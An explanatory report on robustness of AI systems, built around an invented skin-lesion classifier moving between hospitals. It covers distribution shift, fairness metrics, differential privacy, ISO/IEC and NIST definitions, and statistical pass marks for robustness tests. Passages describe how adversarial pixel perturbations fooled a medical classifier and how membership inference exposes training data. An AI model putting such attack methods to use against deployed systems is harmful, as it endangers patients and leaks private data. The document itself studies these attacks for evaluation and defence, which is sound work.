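# Robustness of AI systems: what it means, and how it relates to fairness and data protection

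## The basic ideas: performance, changing conditions, fairness and data protection

Robustness is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to keep working well enough when its inputs, its users or its surroundings change. For example, an image classifier may receive pictures from a new camera, and a chatbot may receive the same request in different words. Researchers define the term in competing ways, but a usable definition has to state which aspect of performance must stay stable, under which changes, and how much decline is tolerable.

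Policy documents usually list robustness next to fairness and privacy as qualities of "trustworthy AI". These qualities affect one another. When conditions change, a system's performance often drops more for one group of people than for another. A developer who wants to check for this needs data about those people, which the law restricts.

### How a model learns and how developers score it

In supervised learning, the most common way to build a classifier, developers collect inputs, such as photographs, along with the right answer for each, called its label. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The purpose is to predict outcomes that are not yet known for new cases (Schenk and Kern, 2024, *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*). Success on the training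 cases is poor evidence that a model can do this, because it can fit their accidental features. Developers therefore keep some of the data out of training and score the model on that part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), medical imaging teams typically divide their data into a training set, a validation set for monitoring progress during training, and a test set for use only at the end.

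The test score is an average. For a model f and n test cases with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. What a buyer wants to know is the expected error, the average over all the new cases that could come along. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which the first number is a valid estimate of the second. The test data must have played no part in building the model. They must be independent draws from one and the same distribution, meaning the frequency with which each combination of input and label turns up. And there must be enough of them.

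Robustness is mostly about the second condition, since a test score only estimates performance on more cases of the same kind. The first condition often fails too. Developers reuse the same test set over many rounds of work, and Castro and colleagues point out that information about it then leaks into training and makes the reported performance unrealistic. A hospital that buys such a model cannot easily find this out afterwards, because it has no confirmed diagnoses for new patients to check the model's output against.

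In an invented example, hospital A has built a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign. On A's test set, it is right for 94% of patients with lighter skin, who make up 90% of the patients there, and for 84% of patients with darker skin, who make up the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 94% + 0.10 × 84% = 93%. Hospital B is about to start using the classifier, and can expect the same accuracy only to the extent that its patients, cameras and diagnoses resemble A's.

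### Changes to a single input

A perturbation is a change to one input. Many are accidental, such as the grainy noise in a photograph taken in poor light. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) calls these natural perturbations and distinguishes them from adversarial ones, which somebody designs to make the model err. An input changed deliberately in this way is an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose.

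In an early demonstration, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained a model to tell malignant from benign skin lesions and then attacked it. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would increase the model's error, then changed all the pixels by a small step in the direction that would. They trimmed any change that exceeded a fixed cap and repeated the procedure 20 times. The model classified 87.6% of the original images correctly but none of the altered ones, which looked the same to a human eye. Its average confidence on the altered images was 100%.

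That version of the attack needs full access to the model. When Finlayson and colleagues instead computed the alterations on a separately trained model of the same design and applied them to the target model, accuracy fell to 37.9%, still worse than a coin toss. Adversarial examples occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, so an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain one. A good score on it is therefore no evidence that the model is safe against an attacker.

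### Shifts in the data as a whole

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, written as p_train ≠ p_test in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Distribution shifts and perturbations can overlap. If B's camera adds the same grain to every photograph, each photograph is perturbed and the distribution of photographs also shifts.

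Write x for the input and y for the label. The probability of meeting a given pair splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y),

where p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x | y) the reverse. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the three textbook kinds of shift by letting one factor change while its partner stays fixed. A change in group shares, or subpopulation shift, needs a different split, p(x, y) = Σ p(g) · p(x, y | g), summed over the groups g. Only the shares p(g) change.

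| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of input occurs | The right label for a given input | A new camera gives redder, sharper photographs |
| Label shift (in medicine, prevalence shift) | How often each outcome occurs | What the inputs look like for a given outcome | A smaller share of the lesions is malignant |
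| Concept shift | The link from input to label | How often each kind of input occurs | B's pathologists call some borderline lesions malignant that A's called benign |
| Subpopulation shift | The shares of the groups | Inputs and labels within each group | More patients have darker skin |

For the last row, if half of B's patients had darker skin and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would be 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 84% = 89%. That is a drop of four points, even though the model would be exactly as good for each patient as before.

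Label shift can make a classifier less useful without changing its accuracy. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of malignant lesions (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 10% of benign ones. If 100 of 1,000 lesions are malignant, it finds 90 and wrongly flags 90 others, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 50%. If only 20 are malignant, it finds 18 and wrongly flags 98 others, and precision falls to about 16%. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, but in the second a dermatologist would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

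Real cases seldom fit neatly into one category in the table. A new camera, for example, can also change how well a photograph shows what is on the skin, and so change how the photograph relates to the diagnosis. Castro and colleagues treat this as a separate "acquisition shift" for that reason. Several shifts can also occur together. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a dermatology model that moved from clinics in the United States to clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where the imaging technology, the patients, the frequency of diseases and the season all differed.

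The right remedy depends on which shift has happened. Simply recalibrating the outputs often corrects for a prevalence shift, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that this relies on no other shift being present. The paper also notes that a change in the images can alter the pattern of outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. So if the classifier suddenly flags more lesions at B, we can't tell from the outputs alone whether the cause is more cancer or a different camera.

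The changes to expect depend partly on where the labels come from. If they come from biopsies, the disease causes what the photograph shows, and Castro and colleagues advise looking for changes in how common the disease is or how it appears on the body. If doctors assign the labels by looking at the photograph, differences in how they label are the more likely problem. This kind of concept shift is hard to fix, and someone may have to relabel part of the data. Biopsy labels are also limited because doctors take biopsies only of lesions that already look suspicious, so a test set built from them does not represent skin lesions in general.

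### Fairness between groups and between individuals

Group fairness asks for equality of some stated rate between groups of people. One version requires equal positive rates. With Ŷ for the model's output (1 for "malignant") and G for the group, this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b),

so that the classifier flags the same share of patients in both groups, whatever the true diagnoses. Another version requires equal error rates: among patients with the same true diagnosis Y, the chance of a wrong output must not depend on the group. For the classifier this would mean equal shares of missed cancers and equal shares of false alarms. The figures from hospital A show overall error rates of 6% and 16%, which is a gap of ten points, but they do not show which kind of error makes up the gap. They give no information about positive rates either.

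The two versions conflict when the groups differ in how often they have the disease. If 10% of lesions are malignant in one group and 2% in another, the classifier with 90% sensitivity and 10% false alarms has equal error rates in both, but it flags 18% of lesions in the first group and 11.6% in the second. An alarm is correct half the time in the first group and about one time in six in the second. Schenk and Kern report more generally that, outside highly stylised cases, no model can have equal positive rates, equal error rates and outputs that mean the same for each group all at once. Equal positive rates are an odd goal for a diagnostic tool, which ought to flag more people where more people are ill. They make more sense where the output gives people something desirable, such as a job interview. Equal error rates also have a drawback, because hospital A could close its gap by making the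 classifier worse for patients with lighter skin, which would help nobody.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups and holds that similar people should receive similar outputs. Schenk and Kern credit Dwork and colleagues with a version in which the distance between two people should limit the distance between their predictions. Two patients with the same lesion but different skin tones should then get nearly the same score. Measuring similarity is difficult because someone has to decide which differences between patients count.

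Fairness results from real data need careful reading. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five image classifiers on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 lesion images mostly of lighter skin, and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá. One model, ResNet50, had a precision of 0.897 on lighter skin and 0.484 on darker skin, a significant difference. The difference in its sensitivity, 0.886 against 0.789, was not significant. In the introduction, they interpret the low precision to mean that the models more often mistake cancers for benign lesions in darker skin. This is a misreading, because low precision reflects false alarms, whereas missed cancers would lower sensitivity.

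The share of malignant lesions in each group also complicates the comparison. If the rates are based on simple counts, the published figures imply that 19 of the 58 images of darker skin showed malignant lesions, about a third, compared with at least 70% of the 107 images of lighter skin. Much of the precision gap could then come from this difference rather than from worse recognition.

The AUROC gives better evidence of a gap because it does not depend on prevalence. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, reports an AUROC 0.07 lower on darker skin across the studies it pools. It also reports the best performance in specialist clinics and the worst with smartphone pictures. The kind of gap in the invented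 example is therefore realistic.

### Data protection and privacy

Data protection is the body of law that governs how organisations may collect, keep and use data about identifiable people. In the European Union, the main text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a passage Vidal and Ferry (2026) quote in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Privacy in the technical sense describes how much a computation's output reveals about the people in the data. A system can satisfy one without the other. A hospital might have every legal permission it needs and still release a model that leaks patient information, or it might use photographs it had no right to use to train a model that leaks almost nothing.

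The standard test for leakage is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models are often more confident on records they were trained on, so an attacker with query access can submit a record and check for unusually high confidence. If a classifier was trained on a cancer clinic's records, membership alone reveals that the person was a patient there. NIST notes that encrypting the data during training does not prevent this, because the information leaks from the finished model's outputs.

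Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, for example a training run that adds noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far one person's record can shift the odds of any result. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, and the output then carries no information about the data at all, which makes it private and useless. At ε = 0.1 one probability can exceed the other by at most 11%, at ε = 1 by a factor of about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor of about 22,000. (In work on adversarial examples the same letter often stands for the largest allowed change to an input, which has nothing to do with privacy.)

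The inequality also limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker knows every other record in A's training set and thinks a certain patient is equally likely to be in the set or not. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure that the patient is in the training set if ε = 0.1, and at most 73% sure if ε = 1. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

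The protection that a quoted ε provides depends on two details. First, many training methods satisfy only a weaker form of the inequality, with a small extra term δ on the right-hand side that allows for rare failures. Second, the unit of protection matters. If A protects single photographs and a patient contributed five, the limit for that patient is 5ε. NIST has issued the *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) for people who have to assess such claims. The noise that provides the guarantee usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and it can affect robustness too.

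## Defining robustness for a particular system

A robustness requirement is useful only if a test can show that the system fails to meet it. Suppose hospital B's contract with the supplier of the skin-lesion classifier says only "The system must be robust." After six months the classifier is missing more cancers than it did at hospital A, and B complains. The supplier can reply that B's camera is to blame and that it promised nothing about cameras, or that a few more missed cancers are normal. B has no answer, because no test result could show that the requirement has been broken.

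### The parts of a robustness claim

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows that general definitions of robustness leave important questions open. A common definition says that a model is robust when small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, but it doesn't specify what counts as a small change or which output matters. The paper then tries a longer definition, in which performance must stay similar when something slightly disturbs the input. This still doesn't specify which disturbances count, how to measure performance, or how similar it must stay. The answers depend on the system and its use, so a system can be robust in one setting and not in another.

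Tamponi and colleagues build on an account by Freiesleben and Grote (2023) that has a place for each of these answers. It treats robustness as a relation between a target, which must stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. The claim also needs a range of changes that it covers, and a tolerance, the largest change in the target that still counts as stable. The target is robust to the modifier if

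d(T₀, T(do M = m)) ≤ τ for every m in R.

T₀ is the value of the target under normal conditions, and T(do M = m) is its value after someone sets the modifier M to m. R is the range of changes, τ is the tolerance, and d is the distance between the two values. If the target is accuracy and the modifier is the camera, each m is one camera, and the formula compares accuracy with that camera to accuracy with the usual one.

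The "do" comes from the theory of causation and means that someone changes the modifier and nothing else. If B compares its own photographs with A's, both the patients and the camera differ, so either could cause a gap in accuracy. Photographing the same lesions with both cameras would isolate the camera's effect.

The words "for every m" make this a worst-case claim. A single camera that pushes the loss above τ makes it false, even if the clinic rarely uses that camera. An estimate of expected performance would weight each camera by how often the clinic uses it, so the estimate could be high even if performance with one camera was poor.

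Under the distance d, improvements and losses both count as departures from stability. That makes sense if the target is, for example, the model's explanation of its output, which should stay the same when the photograph gets a little grainier. When the target is performance, most buyers care only about losses, so the condition becomes T₀ − T(do M = m) ≤ τ, where the left-hand side is the performance drop.

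Tamponi and colleagues condense the account into two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first concerns the target, and they stress that performance measures are not interchangeable. A filter that selects harmless videos for children should have high precision, since wrongly excluding some acceptable videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop may accept false alarms if its system catches most shoplifters. The lesion classifier is closer to the shoplifting case, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

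For the second question, they name three things that determine which changes matter: the use case, the data and the model. A car maker has to worry about attackers, but an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not. Photographs can be noisy or blurred, while text can contain typos and unusual phrasing. The model's design also matters. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside a network during training, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

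### Why stability needs a minimum level

A classifier that labels every lesion benign gives the same output whichever camera took the image. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, count such a model as maximally robust because they want robustness to be separate from accuracy. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, similarly allow that a model can be robust if it performs very poorly in training and equally poorly in testing.

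The always-benign classifier still passes if the test measures performance instead of outputs, because it finds 0% of cancers at both A and B and so its performance drop is zero. A robustness claim therefore needs a minimum level as well as a tolerance, and the minimum has to apply to the right measure. If 10% of lesions are malignant, the always-benign classifier is right 90% of the time and would pass a minimum accuracy of 85% despite finding no cancers.

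Stability does help once a model is good to begin with. Let a be a model's accuracy on the original photographs, c the share of photographs on which some disturbance changes its output, and r the share on which the disturbance changes the right answer. Tibo and colleagues prove that

accuracy after the disturbance ≥ a − c − r.

A correct output can become wrong only if the output or the right answer changes. In the worst case, all of these changes affect photographs that the model had classified correctly. Suppose the classifier is right for 93% of the original photographs. If camera noise changes its output on 4% of them and obscures 1% so badly that the right answer changes, accuracy is still at least 88%. If the labels come from biopsies, the right answer never changes, because noise in a photograph does not change the tissue.

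The tolerance and the minimum level can lead to different choices of which model to buy. Suppose one classifier finds 95% of cancers with the usual camera and 90% with a new one, while a second finds 90% and 88%. With a tolerance of three points, only the second is robust, yet it finds fewer cancers with either camera. If B has already tested every camera it uses, it should prefer the first classifier. That classifier's drop still shows that the supplier's published figure is a poor guide to performance at B, and that the drop might be larger with an untested camera.

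### A complete claim for the lesion classifier

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test photographs at hospital A show malignant lesions. The classifier finds 90 of these and wrongly flags 60 of the 900 benign ones. It therefore classifies 930 photographs correctly, which gives the 93% accuracy from the earlier example.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 1, with fixed weights and a fixed cut-off for "malignant" |
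| Domain of use | Photographs of one skin lesion on an adult, taken by clinic staff |
| Normal conditions | Hospital A's camera and patients |
| Target | Share of malignant lesions found (normally 90%) and share of benign lesions wrongly flagged (normally 6.7%) |
| Modifier | The camera |
| Range of changes | The three camera models at hospital B, on factory settings |
| Tolerance | Three percentage points on each share |
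| Minimum level | At least 87% of malignant lesions found, at most 10% of benign ones wrongly flagged |

This claim can prove false. If the classifier finds 89%, 88% and 84% of malignant lesions with the three cameras, the average is 87%, exactly at the limit. The claim still fails, because the third camera costs six points. The supplier could then improve the model, or B could stop using that camera. (A real test would also have to allow for chance, since each percentage comes from a limited number of photographs.)

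Whether a system counts as robust can depend on the choice of target. If the modifier is the share of patients with darker skin, ranging from 10% to 50%, overall accuracy falls from 93% to 89%, as in the earlier example. That drop exceeds a tolerance of three points, so overall accuracy is not robust. Accuracy within each group is robust because it does not fall, but there is still a ten-point gap between the groups, which the minimum level for each group would have to address.

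### How the official definitions compare

Official definitions have to fit every system, so they leave most of these parts unspecified. The oldest definition considered here comes from software engineering. The article *Robustness (computer science)* traces it to a 1990 glossary by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, gives the definition as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

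The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) sets out the common vocabulary for AI. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025), on testing neural networks statistically, adopts this vocabulary and describes robustness as a system's ability to maintain "its level of performance under any circumstances". An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC 24029-1 (2021), has the same wording, with a note that the circumstances can include hardware failure.

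The standard ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) lists qualities for AI software and places robustness under reliability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, takes its wording on robustness from another vocabulary, the specification ISO/IEC 5723 (2022).

| Definition | What must hold | Under which changes | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE glossary, quoted by SEBoK | Correct functioning | Invalid inputs or stressful conditions | Blank, but a matter of degree |
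| Vocabulary of 22989, as applied in ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Level of performance | Any circumstances | Blank |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Level of functional correctness | Any circumstances | Blank, but a matter of degree |
| AI Risk Management Framework by NIST | Level of performance | A variety of circumstances | Blank |

The IEEE wording suits conventional programs. If someone types letters into a date field, a robust program displays an error message and keeps running. A learned classifier does not reject invalid input unless developers add a check, so it can label a photograph of a shoe "benign". "Correct functioning" is also hard to apply to a model that is wrong for 7% of patients even under normal conditions. The newer definitions refer to the system's own level of performance, so a tester has to first measure that level under those conditions.

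ISO/IEC 25059 replaces "performance" with the narrower "functional correctness", meaning how far the system gives the right results with the precision needed. A note adds that AI systems do not usually achieve this in all observed circumstances. A system could still be robust in principle if it stayed, say, 93% correct everywhere. The list of circumstances is more confused. It begins with unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid data, but later includes generalisation, resilience and reliability as "environmental conditions". These are qualities of a system, and the standard itself classifies robustness under reliability.

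The most important difference is between "any" and "a variety of". A supplier could satisfy "a variety of circumstances" by testing with two similar cameras, but no useful classifier can satisfy "any circumstances". If the only patients one week were those whose lesions the model gets wrong, its accuracy that week would be zero. An attacker can produce the same result with ordinary patients by altering their images, as Finlayson and colleagues did. If hardware failure counts as a circumstance, unplugging the machine would also make the system fail.

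Nobody could check every circumstance either. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 possible values for each of its three colour channels, can take about 10^362,500 forms. ISO/IEC standard 24029-2 (2023) distinguishes demonstrating robustness statistically from proving it. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a precisely described set, however large, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a tiny amount per pixel. The phrase "any circumstances" does not describe a set precisely enough for such a proof.

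The wording will probably last for a while. The draft second edition of 25059, published in Europe as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), keeps "under any circumstances", and voting on it closed in March 2026. The US framework may change sooner, because NIST (2026) has released a draft successor for public comment.

### Narrowing "any circumstances"

Draft 24029-3 treats "any circumstances" as a general goal and sets narrower terms for tests. An organisation has to document the domain of use, which is the set of inputs the system is meant to handle. It also has to state whether a test concerns conditions inside or outside that domain and, if the test method requires it, how the system should respond.

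In-domain robustness covers unusual conditions within the domain. The draft's example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany, which may have to cope with a cheap microphone, background voices or English loanwords. For the lesion classifier, such conditions would include hair across the lesion or a rare type of cancer. In-domain robustness also covers adversarial examples.

Out-of-domain robustness is how well a system performs on inputs outside the domain it was designed for. Testers could play Austrian German to the speech recogniser, which was not designed for it, so that users know what to expect if they speak it. Similarly, B might want to know how well the lesion classifier performs on phone pictures that patients take at home. A poor result would be a good reason not to ask patients for such pictures, though it would not contradict the supplier's claim.

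The boundary between in-domain and out-of-domain is not entirely clear. The draft gives the example of a recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women, but used where 80% of speakers are men. It counts this as out-of-domain, although each speaker is individually within the domain. Yet it describes robustness to distribution shift under in-domain assessment. By these rules, B's larger share of patients with darker skin could count as either. A supplier can avoid the ambiguity by defining the domain by both the permitted inputs and their expected proportions.

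Expected behaviour also needs a definition, because "maintaining performance" can mean different things for different changes:

- **Stability** means that the output does not change at all. If someone rotates a photograph of a lesion, the label should stay the same.
- **Sensitivity** means that the output may change, but only within a set limit. A slightly darker photograph might move the malignancy score by at most 0.05. (This has nothing to do with sensitivity in medicine, the share of cancers found.)
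- **Reachability** applies when a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and concerns whether the system can end up in a certain state. Suppose software uses the classifier's score to schedule each patient's next photograph. The state to rule out might be a patient with a growing lesion who gets no appointment for a year.

The draft adds relevance, which is whether the output was based on the right parts of the input, as judged by a person. It notes that these judgements are subjective and hard to extend from one input to the whole domain.

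Stability is not desirable when the correct answer changes. If a lesion grows and develops an irregular border between two visits, keeping the label "benign" may be a serious fault. Reachability is difficult to test because each output can lead to many sequences of events, and a sample may miss the few that end badly. The draft therefore allows statistical methods only when the space of outputs is small enough and enough sequences are sampled.

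Sometimes it is best for a system not to answer. Under the draft, a system can be robust through organisational measures, for example by detecting an unusual input and handing over to a human operator. The target is then how well the system detects such inputs. For the lesion classifier, B should also limit how often it may refuse. If it rejected every photograph from the new cameras, it would make no mistakes on them, but a doctor would have to examine all of those patients without it.

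### Accuracy, generalisation, reliability, resilience and safety

Several terms overlap with robustness, and documents often use them loosely. ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines accuracy, reliability, resilience, robustness and safety separately. A system can have one of these qualities and lack another.

Accuracy is how close a system's outputs are to the true values. The lesion classifier can be accurate at A and still fail with a new camera, while the classifier that labels every lesion benign is stable but useless.

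Generalisation usually means that a model does about as well on new cases as on its training cases, when both come from the same distribution. Held-out test scores measure generalisation rather than robustness. NIST treats robustness and generalisability as synonyms, which hides the distinction. Researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution generalisation", which is much closer to robustness but doesn't specify which other distribution is meant or how large a loss of performance is acceptable.

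Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. ERA's *Reliability*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, notes that an amount of use, such as kilometres travelled, can replace the time. For a classifier, the equivalent might be 10,000 photographs. Reliability concerns whether a system keeps working under specified conditions, whereas robustness concerns whether it keeps working when conditions change. A classifier that runs for a year at A without a fault is reliable there, but may still fail on its first day at B. If the "given conditions" include all of B's cameras, the classifier has to be robust to them in order to be reliable. This is probably the best argument for classifying robustness under reliability, as 25059 does.

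In the draft of standard 9837, ISO/IEC (2024) define resilience as the ability to provide the required capability in the face of adversity, and note that the capability required during adversity can differ from the normal one. The final version was published in June 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Suppose an attack takes the classifier offline and the clinic's backup plan sends urgent cases to a dermatologist within the hour. If the plan required only that urgent cases be handled, the service was resilient even though the classifier was not robust to the attack.

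Safety means that a system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A classifier that finds 90% of cancers with every camera is robust but still misses one in ten, which is dangerous if doctors stop examining patients it labels benign. A fragile classifier can be fairly safe if a doctor examines every patient anyway. NIST includes some safety in its account of robustness, saying that a robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings. This is a sensible aim, but B should make it a separate requirement, because B cannot tell from a stable score whether the system meets it.

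### What "sustained" adds

Some requirements call for sustained or continuing robustness. The claim must then also state a period, such as "for twelve months after installation", and a schedule of tests within it. T(do M = m, t) denotes the value of the target at time t when M is set to m. The loss must stay within the tolerance for every m in the range and every t in the period.

A robustness claim can become false even if the model's weights stay fixed. For example, a camera maker may change the image processing in a software update, or new kinds of patients may arrive. Draft 24029-3 notes that moving a model to different hardware can change the precision of its arithmetic, and therefore its outputs. Models that keep learning in use can get better on new cases but worse on old ones. The draft requires testers to assess such models on both the previous and the updated data.

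If a model does not keep learning, the organisation has to collect representative data regularly and apply the same thresholds as in the original test, testing more often where the risk is higher. The interval between tests limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. Suppose B photographs 1,000 lesions a month, of which 20 are malignant, and the share of malignant lesions that the classifier detects drops from 90% to 70% just after a test. The classifier then misses four more cancers each month, which adds up to 12 by the next test if B tests quarterly, compared with four if it tests monthly.

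NIST (2026) reported a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof concerns security, where attackers keep looking for new weaknesses, so it does not show how often a hospital should test its cameras.

The contract also has to specify whether the range of changes stays fixed. If B buys a fourth camera in month seven, a claim about the original three does not cover it. The supplier could promise to test new cameras before B uses them, or limit the claim to the original three. In the second case, the claim might stay true all year but cover a shrinking share of B's photographs.

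### Who chooses the changes

If a definition of robustness leaves blanks, suppliers may fill them in to suit themselves. A supplier could choose overall accuracy as the target, a camera almost identical to A's as the only change, and a tolerance of ten points. The classifier would pass, and the supplier could advertise it as robust. Nearly every system is robust to something, so the word would then mean very little.

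But a general definition does not prevent this, because anyone who tests a system against "any circumstances" still has to pick some, and can then report the result without naming them. With a complete claim, B can see that the range does not include its own cameras. Tamponi and colleagues blame overly general standards for leaving providers room to make arbitrary choices.

Disclosure helps only if the buyer knows what to look for, and a hospital's purchasing office may not know that a camera's software matters. Someone other than the supplier therefore needs a say in the choices. The ISO/IEC 24029-1 workflow begins by stating the targets, measures and decision criteria, which stakeholders can then be asked to approve. Draft 24029-3 requires organisations to justify their thresholds and to show that any split of the test data does not skew the result. Tamponi and colleagues want field-specific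 standards that name the relevant risks, and a shared collection of test methods that providers can add to. A dermatology standard could list cameras, lighting and skin tones that every supplier has to include in its tests.

A supplier can still narrow the domain of use. If it excludes patients with darker skin, poor results for them no longer count against its claim. This will lose the supplier business only if B notices the exclusion, which means B could not properly use the product for many of its patients. B can check by counting how many of its last 1,000 patients fall within both the domain and the tested range. If 400 do not, the claim covers 60% of B's work, even if the classifier did well in the tests.

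No list can include changes nobody has thought of, although NIST wants robustness to extend to uses that developers did not anticipate. Draft 24029-3 partly addresses this with two methods. Testers derive likely changes from the domain of use, for instance by dividing a car's surroundings into weather, lighting and road conditions. They also collect failures from the field to find kinds of change they missed. When B's staff discover that a new brand of skin marker confuses the classifier, the supplier should add that marker to the range and test again. Until then, the supplier has no basis for calling the classifier robust to it.

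## Measuring robustness and setting a pass mark

The tolerance in the robustness claim serves as the pass mark for a test. Comparing the measured loss with this tolerance is easy. It is harder to choose a measure that suits the change, since a new camera and a deliberate attack need different measures, and to collect enough test cases for a reliable result.

### The procedure in the draft standard

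ISO/IEC's draft standard 24029-3 describes how to test neural networks, the type of model behind most image classifiers and language models. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft in April 2026. The procedure comes down to five steps:

1. At the start of a project, the organisation chooses the changes that the system has to withstand. It describes their kind, range and intensity, and gives reasons for the choice.
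2. It fixes a threshold before the test. If it cannot do so at the start, it sets one during development, after measuring how well the system performs under normal conditions.
3. It tests each change separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations.
4. It compares the result with the threshold. The result is either the performance drop or the share of test cases that fail, and the system passes if this number is below the threshold.
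5. It repeats the test in operation with the same thresholds.

It matters that the limit is set before testing, because a supplier that first measures a drop of five points and then sets the limit at six will always pass. Testing combinations of conditions matters because their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a blurrier camera lowers accuracy by three points and dim light also lowers it by three. Together they could lower it by ten, if many photographs remain readable with one defect but not with both.

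The draft gives no numbers for the threshold, but tells organisations to consider the task, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice. One way to choose a number is to work back from the consequences. Hospital B's system labels 1,000 lesions a month, so a six-point drop in overall accuracy means 60 more wrong labels. If a doctor checks every label, B can ask whether that doctor has time to correct 60 more. About 20 of the lesions are malignant, so if B instead sets the limit on the share of cancers found, each five-point drop means one more missed cancer a month. A six-point limit might be acceptable for overall accuracy but far too generous for the share of cancers found.

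### A worked test of a blurrier camera

The simplest measure is the performance drop, A₀ − A₁, where A₀ is the accuracy under normal conditions and A₁ the accuracy under changed ones. Suppose B's new camera takes blurrier photographs, and B and the supplier have agreed that overall accuracy may fall by at most six points. The classifier is right on 93% of the photographs from the usual camera and 88% of those from the new one. The drop is five points, so the classifier seems to pass.

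Both percentages come from samples, however. If the two test sets are independent and contain n₀ and n₁ photographs, the 95% margin of error for the drop is about

1.96 × √( A₀(1 − A₀)/n₀ + A₁(1 − A₁)/n₁ ).

With 10,000 photographs in each set, the drop is 5 points, give or take 0.8. The whole range from 4.2 to 5.8 is below the limit, so the classifier passes. With 500 photographs in each set, the drop is 5 points, give or take 3.6. The range from 1.4 to 8.6 includes the limit, so B needs more photographs to tell whether the classifier passes.

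The pass rule in ISO/IEC's draft compares the measured drop with the threshold without accounting for this margin, so the classifier would pass in both cases. If the true drop were eight points, a test with two sets of 500 photographs would still show a drop of less than six points about 15% of the time, and the classifier would pass. A supplier free to repeat the test with new photographs would get a pass within three attempts about 39% of the time. B can prevent this by requiring the upper end of the range to lie below the threshold. The supplier then has a reason to run a large test, because the classifier will rarely pass a small one.

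If the measured drop is five points, each set needs about 6,600 photographs to bring the upper end of the confidence interval down to six. B would need fewer if it photographed each lesion with both cameras. This would produce what the draft calls "minimal pairs", in which the two inputs differ only in the change under test. Suppose the new camera turns 6% of the labels from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. The drop is again five points, but about 2,600 lesions are enough, because both cameras are tested on the same easy and difficult lesions.

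A test that is large enough for one target can be too small for another. If 10% of 10,000 photographs show malignant lesions, the share of cancers found depends on only 1,000 of them. If that share falls from 90% to 85%, the margin of error on the 5-point drop is 2.9 points. The margin is wider still for cancers within a small group of patients, where the camera may do more harm than it does overall.

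### Counting failed tests

For some changes, the tester does not need to know the right answer. To test stability under rotation, for example, the tester can rotate 1,000 photographs and count how many labels change. ISO/IEC's draft suggests this method for changes that people understand well enough to model. One of its examples is CheckList, which tests language software by swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adding a random web address to the end of a message, and checking whether the output changes.

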